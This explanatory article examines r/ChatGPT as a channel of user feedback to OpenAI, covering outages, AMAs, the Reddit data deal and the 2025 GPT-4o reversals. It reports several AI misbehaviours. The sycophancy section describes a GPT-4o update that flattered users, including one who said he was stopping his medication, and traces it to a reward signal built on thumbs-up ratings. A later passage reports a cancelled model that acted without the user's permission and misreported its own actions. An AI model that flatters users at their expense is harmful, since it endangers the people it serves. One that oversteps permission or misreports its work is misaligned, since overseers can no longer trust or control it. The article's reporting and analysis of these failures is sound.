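# r/ChatGPT as a feedback channel for OpenAI and a source for journalists

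## The forum and OpenAI's other ways of hearing from users, 2022 to 2024

r/ChatGPT is a forum on the discussion site Reddit for people who use ChatGPT, the chatbot that the company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It opened the following day, as Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, record. Users bring the chatbot's answers there to admire or mock, ask one another for help, and complain when the product changes or breaks. OpenAI neither owns nor runs the forum, and it has many other ways to learn what its users think. Yet its executives have answered questions there, and in 2025 the company reversed a product decision while users were protesting in it.

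How much the forum matters to OpenAI depends on whether one counts the complaints that staff read, the ones they answer, or the ones that lead to changes. Staff may read a complaint without answering it, or answer it without changing anything. Even when the company changes course after a complaint, it may have done so for other reasons.

### A forum run by volunteers

Reddit is divided into topic forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Under Reddit's site policy, some users "help manage the community as moderators" and enforce its local rules, while Reddit's employees enforce the site-wide ones. In early 2025 the sidebar of r/ChatGPT displayed "Not affiliated with OpenAI" above six rules. Most were routine, such as bans on sexual content and self-advertising. Under one rule, moderators remove posts that only ask whether ChatGPT is down and leave the question to a pinned FAQ.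 Such posts are crude but are the quickest sign of an outage, so anyone who monitors the forum for problems sees only some of the reports.

Readers largely determine which posts are visible by voting them up or down. A problem that thousands of people share can therefore rise within hours, and the replies provide a rough check because other users try the same thing and report back. But a serious fault that affects fifty accounts may get no votes. Jokes do well too. In 2023 Sherwood News' *Subpar* found that the most-liked post of the previous month was a meme about a "dumbed down" ChatGPT. OpenAI could learn the forum's mood from a meme, but not which prompt had failed or on which model.

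The forum had 2.8 million members at that point. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, put it at 7.4 million, more than four times the size of r/OpenAI, a separate subreddit about the company. The latest dated figure is 11.8 million, from The Hive Index's *12 Online Communities for GPT*, a directory page updated on 3 June 2026. These totals overstate the audience because they include subscribers who have stopped reading. Sherwood News found that daily comments had fallen to roughly half their April 2023 level while membership was still growing. The people who post are also not representative of ChatGPT's users.

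### What OpenAI can learn without Reddit

OpenAI gathers much of what it knows about its users inside ChatGPT. Users can rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and each rating is linked to a particular answer in a particular conversation, a link that a screenshot on Reddit usually lacks. The rating records whether the user liked the answer, so a flattering answer can score better than a correct one. This weakness contributed to a failed model update in 2025. OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which it gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with that of everyone else. Because the groups otherwise match, the company can attribute a difference between them to the new version. But the tests cover only the outcomes OpenAI chose to measure, and they don't reveal faults that affect both groups equally.

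OpenAI also learns about its users from usage data. For a 2026 study of how people's use of ChatGPT develops, it drew a 0.1% sample of recently created accounts, counted their messages, and used a classifier to sort those messages into 53 categories. From records like these, the company can see what people do with ChatGPT and whether they come back, but not how much each use matters to them. A person may care most about a use that accounts for few of their messages. An earlier analysis of usage data put messages about companionship or social and emotional matters at only 1.9% of the total, and Dai and colleagues object that frequency alone gives an incomplete picture of a product's impact.

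Users can explain problems to OpenAI in their own words through support tickets, an official server on the chat platform Discord, and a developer forum on OpenAI's website. A ticket can include account details and an exact description of the fault, but other users cannot see it, so they cannot add that they have the same problem. Discord is public and fast, but messages scroll out of view. Threads on the developer forum stay visible, so some ChatGPT subscribers complained there. Many of them received an automated reply. A poster in the thread *Why is OpenAI Community quietly unlisting legitimate technical feedback?* received one that read, "The ChatGPT team doesn't monitor this forum," and directed them to Discord and the support pages.

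After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a user objected to this arrangement in the thread *Closing User Feedback Posts Isn't a Solution*. The user wrote that tickets vanish into a "black hole" and that "Discord is noise, and support is one-way." One of the volunteers who run OpenAI's forum replied that they had no resources to handle ChatGPT's roughly 700 million users, and listed support, Discord, r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT as the places that did take ChatGPT issues. The automated notice did not mention Reddit. Referring users to r/ChatGPT was customary, but it came with no promise that anybody from the product team would read their posts.

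OpenAI's quickest public replies have come from staff accounts on X, formerly Twitter. A user who gets one at least knows that someone read the complaint. But X favours short exchanges and people with large followings, and an executive's reply reveals little about how common a problem is.

OpenAI also used an improvised survey on Discord to help set the $20 monthly price of its first subscription. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in *Inside ChatGPT*, an interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky recorded the day before GPT-5 launched. Demand kept causing outages, and OpenAI needed to start charging quickly. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted, Turley said his solution was to "ship a Google Form to Discord with the four questions" of a standard pricing survey named after the economist Peter van Westendorp. The survey asks people at what price a product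 would be too expensive, start to seem expensive, be a bargain, and be so cheap that they would doubt its quality. The acceptable range lies between the points where the curves of answers cross. OpenAI had been debating a slightly higher price before it settled on $20.

User feedback clearly shaped this decision, but it came from people keen enough to have joined the company's Discord, who were not representative of the public. Rachitsky's notes on the interview also list TikTok comments as a primary channel of user research in the early days. People on TikTok were showing one another uses that the company had not planned for, and the comments showed what viewers thought of them. Neither the Discord example nor the TikTok one mentions Reddit.

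### Three early faults

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles, but not the contents, of strangers' conversations in the sidebar that lists past chats. BGR's *ChatGPT Is Down After Bug Exposed User Chats* reported that a Reddit user, Competitive-Hair-311, asked whether someone had hacked ChatGPT and described titles about Xi Jinping and Chinese socialism. That thread was on r/ChatGPT, though the press tended to credit only "Reddit". BBC's *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories* (2023) and Mashable's *ChatGPT was shut down due to a bug* (2023) mention similar reports on Twitter.

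OpenAI took the service offline that morning. A spokesperson said it did so after hearing users' reports, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Shut Down ChatGPT to Fix Bug Exposing User Chat Titles* (2023). This is good evidence that complaints prompted the shutdown, but the spokesperson named no site, so it doesn't show which complaints. OpenAI's public status log, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), shows that engineers found the cause a little over two hours after the first entry and restored the service to everyone about ten hours after it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on Twitter in posts that The Express Tribune's *ChatGPT-owner OpenAI fixes 'significant issue' exposing user chat titles* (2023) reproduced.

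The company then published a technical account. OpenAI kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store. Its servers reached the cache through a shared pool of connections managed by an open-source library. Each connection had two queues, one for requests and one for responses. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the connection and went to the next request that used it. This usually produced an error, but occasionally the leftover data matched the type the new request expected, and the user received somebody else's information. A server change at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March had caused a spike in cancelled requests, so the fault had been active for about nine hours when the exposure ended.

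OpenAI would probably have found the bug without users' help, but later. Engineers could have noticed the errors it caused, but the dangerous cases looked like normal traffic. OpenAI's list of fixes included better logging "to identify when this is happening", which suggests that its earlier logs were inadequate. Users would presumably have soon reported the same problem through support tickets as they did on Reddit. They missed the more serious part of the problem, which nobody could have discovered from a screenshot of the sidebar. OpenAI's own investigation found that the bug might also have exposed payment-related information, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during the nine-hour window.

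In late 2023, users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, complained on r/ChatGPT, the developer forum and X that it had become "lazy". They said that when asked for a program, it would write a fragment and leave them to fill in the rest. On 7 December OpenAI replied from its ChatGPT account on X that it had heard the feedback, had not updated the model since 11 November, and was looking for a fix. In late January 2024 it released a new preview version of GPT-4 Turbo to developers, partly to reduce this "laziness", and in early February Altman wrote on X that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy.

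User complaints probably mattered more here than in the March case, because no alarm existed for this fault. A short answer is not an error, and many users want short answers. The ChatGPT account acknowledged that only some prompts might be affected and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice such patterns. Posts of this kind are still hard to use as evidence, because people on r/ChatGPT had been calling the model "dumbed down" for months, and a post saying so reads much the same whether or not the model has changed. OpenAI acknowledged the complaint and released a fix but never published a cause, so it remains unclear how much of the laziness was new. The company's reply thanked users in general, and there is no basis for crediting r/ChatGPT more than the other places where people were saying the same thing.

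On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users answers that started sensibly and then turned into nonsense, with invented words, sudden changes of language or endless repetition. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica reported that r/ChatGPT was filling with examples. OpenAI opened an incident on its status page for "unexpected responses" and had the service working normally by the next day. It explained that a chatbot uses calculated probabilities to pick numbers that stand for pieces of text. According to the company, an optimisation released that day had made certain graphics processors return slightly wrong results, so the model picked the wrong numbers.

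The forum supplied vivid examples very quickly. OpenAI would almost certainly have learned of the problem soon without them, because its engineers had just changed the system and gibberish gives almost any user reason to click thumbs-down and file a support ticket.

### Reddit posts as data

By the spring of 2024 OpenAI and the forum were in more direct contact, though it did not always go smoothly. In May the moderators received a copyright complaint, apparently from OpenAI, over their use of the ChatGPT logo. The subreddit had 5.4 million members by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hits subreddit with copyright claim for using ChapGPT logo*. One moderator doubted that the company had sent the complaint, because Reddit does not verify who files one. The same moderator said that most of the OpenAI employees they had talked to appreciated the subreddit. A day later the moderators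 said OpenAI had given them permission to keep the logo. Altman also answered questions on r/ChatGPT about the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. A moderator's word is weak evidence, but together with Altman's participation it indicates that some staff knew the forum and were willing to talk there.

OpenAI and Reddit announced an agreement on 16 May. Under the terms OpenAI (2024) published, OpenAI gets structured, real-time access to posts and comments through Reddit's Data API, so that ChatGPT can draw on Reddit content, especially about recent topics. Reddit gets to build features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI becomes an advertising partner. Fortune (2024) reported that the agreement also lets OpenAI train its models on the posts. Columbia Journalism Review gives the agreement's estimated value as around $70 million a year. The agreement came up for renewal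 in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, and Quartz (2026) still described the partnership as current in July of that year.

Entities affiliated with Altman held 8.7% of Reddit's shares in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Listed as Major Reddit Shareholder in IPO Filing* (2024). Before Reddit's stock-market listing in March, Fortune (2024) reported that the holding carried 9.1% of the votes and would be worth $413.4 million at $34 a share. When OpenAI announced its deal with Reddit, it disclosed that Altman was a shareholder and said that its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had led the deal and its independent board had approved it. The conflict of interest concerns money paid for data, and is no reason to think that OpenAI's product managers read r/ChatGPT more closely.

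OpenAI can use the Reddit data feed without any employee reading the posts, because software processes the text both when ChatGPT looks up a thread to answer a question and when OpenAI trains a model on threads. In training, a post complaining that GPT-4 is lazy is more English text from which the model learns to predict words. The amount of Reddit content that ChatGPT displays can also change for reasons unrelated to feedback. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports measurements by the tracking firm Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of the sources cited by ChatGPT's search fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% within weeks in August 2026. r/ChatGPT is public, so OpenAI's staff could read it before the agreement, and nothing in the announcement commits them to doing so.

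## The October 2024 AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil and colleagues

On 31 October 2024, five months after the data agreement, OpenAI's executives spent an hour and a half answering users' questions on r/ChatGPT. The session was an AMA ("ask me anything"), a scheduled Reddit thread in which named guests take questions from anyone who posts. The executives said a good deal about then-unreleased products, and enough time has passed to check most of it.

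### Ninety minutes on launch day

That morning OpenAI had launched ChatGPT search, which lets the chatbot look things up on the web and link to its sources. Paying subscribers got it at once and free users had to wait, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). The AMA ran from 10:30 to noon Pacific time. OpenAI introduced the session as a celebration of its arrival on Reddit and invited questions about search, voice, its research plans and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

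The introduction listed five guests: Altman, chief product officer Kevin Weil, research head Mark Chen, engineering head Srinivas Narayanan and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Martin put the number of answered questions at about 60 in *redditで開催されたOpenAIのAMAの回答まとめ*, a Japanese translation of the thread. Weil wrote about half of the answers collected there, Altman and Narayanan just under a quarter each, Chen four and Pachocki none. Pachocki may still have answered something, because the collection lacks some exchanges that appear in Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI executives outline future plans in Reddit AMA*.

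Users asked far more questions than that. A Mashable article, reposted by Creative Collaboration as *OpenAI’s Sam Altman had an AMA on Reddit* (2024), described a "seemingly endless barrage" of them. Many replies were very short. Weil named sushi as a favourite pasta and answered "no" when a user asked whether OpenAI could name its models better.

### What the executives said

Several users asked when GPT-5 would arrive. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "some very good releases" coming that year, but "nothing that we are going to call gpt-5". When a user asked why it was taking so long, he replied that the company was prioritizing o1 and its successors. OpenAI had released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, only as a preview. Altman added that the models had become complex and that OpenAI had to make hard choices about where to use its computing power.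 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*, a CNBC report published by NBC Los Angeles, led with this answer. It was one of the more informative replies in the thread, since companies seldom mention such limits when they announce a product.

Weil answered a question about when the full o1 would come out with a picture of a character holding a ball marked "SOON", and Narayanan confirmed that it would be noticeably better than the preview. Weil expected the o series and the ordinary GPT models to converge eventually. Asked whether ChatGPT would one day carry out tasks on its own and message users first, he predicted that this would be "a big theme in 2025". Altman thought that agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would feel like the next giant breakthrough.

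When a user said the image generator DALL-E 3 was outdated, Altman replied that the next update would be "worth the wait", but that OpenAI had no release plan. Chen answered "Soon!" to a question about image generation in GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model at the time. The executives do not seem to have coordinated their answers beforehand.

Altman wrote that ChatGPT was "obviously not a therapist" but that many people clearly got value from talking to it about their problems. He had seen startups exploring this area and hoped one would build something great. A user asked for a setting that would let adults turn on sexual content. Altman said that OpenAI believed in "treating adult users like adults", but that getting this right would take a lot of work and the company had more urgent priorities.

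Robison and Roth (2024), in *Openai Archive*, a page of short posts from The Verge, noted that the executives had also "artfully dodged" questions. One user asked how they were coping with the departure of senior colleagues and how close OpenAI was to AGI. Narayanan answered only the first part. Another user asked each of the five guests a separate question, including one to Altman about which effects of AI on society kept him awake. Only Narayanan replied, about voice features. Altman did answer "what did Ilya see?", a running joke about Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had helped to remove him for a few days in 2023. He replied "the transcendent future" and praised Sutskever.

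Website owners asked how to get their pages into ChatGPT's search results. Weil said that much was still unclear and asked for feedback. Mashable called his answer a "big fat non-answer", which seems harsh given that the product was a few hours old. Martin's collection has no vote counts and leaves out unanswered questions, so it doesn't show how many popular questions the guests passed over.

Some press coverage misreported the answers. NDTV's *Here's What OpenAI's Sam Altman Has To Say About New Innovations* (2024) quoted Weil as saying that ChatGPT's limit on how much text it could handle at once was "way too small", but a user had written that, and Weil had replied, "Agree. We're working on it!" The headline *ChatGPT-5 won't be coming in 2025, according to Sam Altman* gave the wrong year, since Altman had said "this year", meaning 2024.

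### What became of the answers

Most of the product answers held up.

| Statement on 31 October 2024 | Later event | Date | Existing plan, or changed by a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model called GPT-5 this year | OpenAI released GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Existing plan |
| Full o1 "soon" | OpenAI released it alongside the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro | 5 December 2024 | Existing plan |
| GPT and o series will converge | GPT-5 combined fast and reasoning models in one product | 7 August 2025 | Existing expectation |
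| Agents a big theme in 2025 | OpenAI released Operator, then ChatGPT agent | 23 January and 17 July 2025 | Existing plan |
| New image model, no release plan | OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o | 25 March 2025 | Work already under way |
| ChatGPT camera mode, no exact date | OpenAI added live video to voice mode | 12 December 2024 | Work already under way |
| Sora, a video generator, needs safety work and computing power | OpenAI released it, and later shut the Sora app | 9 December 2024; March 2026 | Existing plan |
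| ChatGPT is not a therapist; startups may build one | Families sued OpenAI over suicides | From August 2025 | An opinion; no plan given |
| Adult content "some day" | Altman announced it; OpenAI then shelved it | October 2025; March 2026 | Existing aim, not carried out |

The camera answer came only six weeks before the release, when the work must have been well advanced, so users could infer little from the lack of a date. Weil's forecast of convergence came true in a limited sense. Users saw GPT-5 as one product, but a router chose which of several models answered each prompt. Altman's "bold prediction" for 2025, that AI would "saturate all the benchmarks", was wrong. Scores on hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam still had plenty of room for improvement when the year ended.

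Agents remained a major concern after 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model would go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and was not always honest about what it had done.

No answer in the table shows a user changing OpenAI's plans. The suggestions most likely to have done so were small. One user wanted a hands-free way to end a voice conversation, and Weil, the head of product, replied, "I love this idea. Sharing with the team now!" There is no sign of what the team then did. Altman liked a proposal for accounts that would show publishers how often ChatGPT cited them, and said OpenAI would discuss it but had no current plans. A doctor asked for models trained on medical literature, and Weil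 asked which sources the existing models lacked.

Altman publicly endorsed users' request for adult content twice, but objections from people closer to the company prevailed. A year after the AMA, he announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and again appealed to the principle of treating adults like adults. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

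Altman's answer about therapy looks worse in hindsight. He had left the problem to startups, but people kept confiding in ChatGPT itself. In 2025 he warned on a podcast that such conversations lack the legal confidentiality of a session with a therapist, according to Tom's Guide's *Here's why you shouldn't use ChatGPT as your therapist*. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman. PolitiFact reported that seven other parties filed suits in November over deaths and mental health emergencies. The r/ChatGPT exchange was an early public sign that users cared about the subject, but Altman's reply did not indicate that OpenAI planned to act on it.

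### The question of openness, in three sessions

The October 2024 AMA was the first time the people in charge of ChatGPT's product, research and engineering had appeared together on r/ChatGPT, but OpenAI's leaders had done AMAs before. The research team held one on r/MachineLearning in January 2016, weeks after the organisation's founding, with guests including Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Sutskever, then research director. Altman was not among them, but he had answered questions about the Model Spec on r/ChatGPT earlier in 2024. Flanders nonetheless wrote in *OpenAI previews an exciting future during Reddit AMA* that OpenAI had now completed "an internet rite of passage", as though its leaders had never done an AMA.

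Users asked about openness in the 2016 session, and again in October 2024 and January 2025. In 2016 one user asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman replied, in an answer Futurism reprinted, that only the mission of benefiting humanity was fixed and everything else was "a tactic". He said publishing research and code was the best tactic for the time being, but OpenAI would put safety first if it could not have both. He gave several paragraphs of reasoning, far more than most questioners got in 2024.

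By October 2024, OpenAI was keeping the weights of its main models private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A user on r/ChatGPT asked why the company had become more closed. Altman replied that open-source models had an important place, but that selling access to its own models made it easier for OpenAI to meet its safety standard. He also said he would like to open-source more in future.

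Three months later, OpenAI gave a different answer about releasing model weights. On 31 January 2025, the day the company released its reasoning model o3-mini, six OpenAI staff held a one-hour AMA on r/OpenAI. VICE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side’* reported about 2,000 comments. When a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights, Altman said that the company was discussing it, that he personally thought it had been "on the wrong side of history", and that it needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all colleagues agreed and that it was not the highest priority, according to Willison's copy of the full answer.

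Altman announced plans for an open-weight language model at the end of March, and OpenAI released two on 5 August 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The January question is unlikely to have been the cause. Altman said the discussion was already under way, and a user who asked much the same thing in October had received a defence of the closed approach. Between the two sessions, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model with open weights, and that release explains the change better. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) put Altman's remark in that context, and Altman conceded in the same thread that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead" than before.

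In another answer from January, Weil said OpenAI was working on showing users more of its models' reasoning, according to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article. Within a week, on 6 February, the company began displaying a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning. Users had wanted this for months, so their demand may well have mattered, but Weil was describing work that had begun before anyone posted in the thread.

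### Publicity or a real exchange

There are good reasons to regard the October session as publicity. OpenAI held it on the day it launched Search in ChatGPT, and Weil used it to promote the product. When a user asked whether anything exciting would launch that year, he replied, "We launched Search in ChatGPT this morning, since you asked :)". Altman, a former Reddit director, also had a financial interest in the site's success. CNBC valued his Reddit shares at almost $1.5 billion that day, after strong results had raised the share price by 42% on the Wednesday. A single AMA could hardly have affected the price much.

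The executives discussed departures, computing shortages and their search product's reliance on Microsoft's Bing, which Narayanan confirmed. They had not chosen these subjects, and publicity alone would not have required them to answer. Weil also asked users several questions. For ninety minutes, users could question the people responsible for ChatGPT and perhaps get a reply, which almost never happens with a support ticket.

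On balance, the session was a promotional event in which users learned some true and useful things. OpenAI chose the time, the guests and the occasion, and it gave users far more information than it received from them. Most later sessions followed the same arrangement. OpenAI's developer forum lists Reddit AMAs in 2025 for its coding tool Codex and its developer conference, and TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reported that executives held another the day after GPT-5's debut. An AMA in April 2025 was different because it followed a failed update. Users did not always welcome the promotional sessions. When OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on r/OpenAI in November 2025, The Decoder found more than 1,200 comments within hours. Most were sharply critical, and staff replied to only a small fraction.

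## Complaints and product reversals, April 2025 to 2026

Twice in 2025, OpenAI undid a change to ChatGPT while users were complaining about it on Reddit. The April AMA followed the first reversal. Both changes involved GPT-4o. In April, users objected that the model, then ChatGPT's default, flattered them, but in August many were furious that OpenAI had taken it away, partly because they missed its warmth.

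### The flattering update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. People had noticed it in ChatGPT well before April 2025. Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for months. He had already advised users to pretend their work was somebody else's if they wanted an honest opinion.

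On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the problem noticeably worse. When a Reddit user told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication, it replied "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that ChatGPT also praised another user's business idea, which was literally "shit on a stick". In an X post reproduced by Fortune, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". If more than one update was at fault, at least some of the earlier complaints were probably right.

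OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. To train such an update, the company has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are biased towards agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

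None of the metrics OpenAI checked before the launch showed that the model was sycophantic. It did well on prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

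OpenAI spent the following weekend monitoring usage and "internal signals, including user feedback". By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. "User feedback" could just as easily mean thumbs ratings or support tickets as Reddit posts.

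Reddit users were in one respect better placed to notice this fault than the people in the A/B test, who were judging answers that flattered them. Thousands of Reddit users who saw a screenshot of the flattery had not received it themselves and could see how absurd it was. But users were posting similar examples on X, and OpenAI's own testers had sensed a problem before anyone outside the company saw the model. Complaints very likely hastened the rollback, though nothing ties it to those on r/ChatGPT in particular.

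Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions about the episode in a Reddit AMA. She conceded that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback, according to a Georgetown Law brief that does not name the subreddit. Her answer gave Reddit users part of the explanation before the full account appeared. Willison called OpenAI's first public statement "relatively thin".

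In the May account, OpenAI promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, to try an opt-in testing phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and to announce even subtle changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought these promises were insufficient. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he argued that the expert testers should have a veto and pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal.

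### The removal and return of GPT-4o, August 2025

Three months later, on 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed eight models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o and o3, without a transition period. Each account lost the old models when it received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) explains that OpenAI wanted to get rid of a confusing menu of models. Many people had stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default, missing a year of improvements. Developers could still use the old models through OpenAI's programming interface.

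Dana (2025) wrote in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed to a customer in June that the company would not remove any existing models after GPT-5 came out.

r/ChatGPT filled with complaints almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users had lost a working method that depended on a particular model. Others had lost something closer to a companion, and one post, with 10,000 upvotes, described how GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression. A comment that Willison quoted made a more practical case. Its writer used GPT-4o for creative collaboration and role-play, and had no need of a better coding model.

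On Friday 8 August, Altman and members of the GPT-5 team held an AMA on r/ChatGPT (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout*). Requests to bring back GPT-4o were the most common theme. When a user complained that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", Altman called this an "evocative image" and said OpenAI was working on something. Shortly before noon Pacific time, he said of GPT-4o, "we are going to bring it back for plus users", who paid $20 a month. He added that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support the model.

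According to Dana, GPT-4o reappeared on some accounts on 8 and 9 August, mostly behind a setting called "Show legacy models", and then vanished again. Many Plus subscribers never saw the setting. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) says only that OpenAI restored access over the weekend. Dana's timeline describes one customer's experience, and the rollout differed between accounts, so it can't establish how many people lost the model twice. On 12 August Altman announced on X that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it. Subscribers could also restore o3 and GPT-4.1 through a separate setting.

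Reports date the reversal differently. Platformer reported that Altman said on Sunday 10 August that GPT-4o would return, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) says he announced it in a post on Tuesday. Altman's Reddit comment came before both. Willison copied it into his blog six minutes after it appeared, so OpenAI had committed to bringing back GPT-4o by midday on Friday. The later dates refer to further announcements and the rollout.

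OpenAI reversed only part of its decision. GPT-5 remained the default, and free users did not get GPT-4o back. In the AMA, Altman also promised to double Plus subscribers' usage limits, and told a user who wanted a plan between $20 and $200 a month that OpenAI would "do something here". By October 2026 the company was selling a plan called Pro 100, which appears to fill that gap, alongside its $200 Pro 200.

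### A broken router and a missing model

Part of the anger on launch day had a technical cause. GPT-5's router, which picked a model for each prompt, failed for much of Thursday, and Altman said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI repaired the router by Friday, said it would adjust how the router chose models, and planned to show users which model was answering.

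The router fault makes the first day's posts hard to interpret. A user who wrote that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o might have been comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5's weakest variant. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, leaves out this possibility by describing the outcry as a reaction to GPT-5's personality rather than to bugs. Still, repairing the router could not satisfy people who wanted GPT-4o's style, and they kept asking for it afterward.

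OpenAI needed users far less to detect the router failure than to learn that people missed a model's manner. Altman called the failure a "sev", engineers' shorthand for a serious incident, and a company can detect such a failure from its own systems, which have no alarm for the second problem.

### Why OpenAI gave way

OpenAI decided to bring back GPT-4o within roughly a day of retiring it, and Altman thanked users for "the feedback (and the passion!)" in the comment announcing the reversal. The company had previously announced no plan to restore the model, which suggests that the feedback influenced the decision. OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, an excerpt from The Verge, reports that Altman himself made the decision after users protested on Reddit and X.

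Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that the Reddit comments were "really interesting to read" because they showed how polarized users were, and that the strength of their feelings had "recalibrated me a bit" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT*). He did not name a subreddit, and he had noticed fans of GPT-5 as well as of GPT-4o. His remark is good evidence that Reddit changed how he saw ChatGPT's users, but weaker evidence that it changed the decision to keep GPT-4o. He also said that failing to keep GPT-4o available "at least in the interim, was a miss", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025).

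The protests showed OpenAI that users missed GPT-4o, which its usage data could not have shown. GPT-4o had been the default, and heavy use of a default doesn't show whether people would miss it. Once OpenAI had removed the model, most users could no longer choose it, so there was no usage to measure. Altman told reporters at a dinner, described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, that the company had assumed nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade.

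Users also complained outside Reddit. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The campaign clearly had a large base outside r/ChatGPT, though an eight-month total can't show whether the protest was larger on X or Reddit on the first day.

Fear of cancellations may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o, which it did only for paying users. At the dinner, a week after the launch, Altman said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day, which is evidence against a mass departure. But that figure does not separate paying subscribers from other users, and OpenAI could have worried about losing subscribers before many had left.

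The protest best explains the reversal, and a large share of it took place on r/ChatGPT. The AMA probably led Altman to make the promise sooner, because people repeatedly made the same request to him in public. If the forum had not existed, many of the same people would have complained on X, and OpenAI would probably still have reversed its decision within days.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users soon found that ChatGPT sometimes answered with another model even when they had selected GPT-4o. In September OpenAI began testing a safety system that could switch individual messages to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whatever model the user had picked. After what he called "strong reactions", Turley explained the system in a post on X, which Willison reproduced. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations were therefore likely to be switched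 to another model partway through one.

Those users voiced their anger in the GPT-5.1 AMA on r/OpenAI in November. The Decoder reported that the post announcing it received more than 1,300 downvotes. Users complained that the safety system diverted them when they vented about work or wrote violent scenes for Dungeons & Dragons, and they asked for a way to switch it off. Staff left many of the most popular questions unanswered, and some of their answers may have been hidden because Reddit collapses comments that receive enough downvotes. OpenAI said at the end that it had "a lot of feedback to work on". The Decoder cautioned that r/OpenAI attracts technically skilled enthusiasts, whereas OpenAI had designed the safety system for a much wider public.

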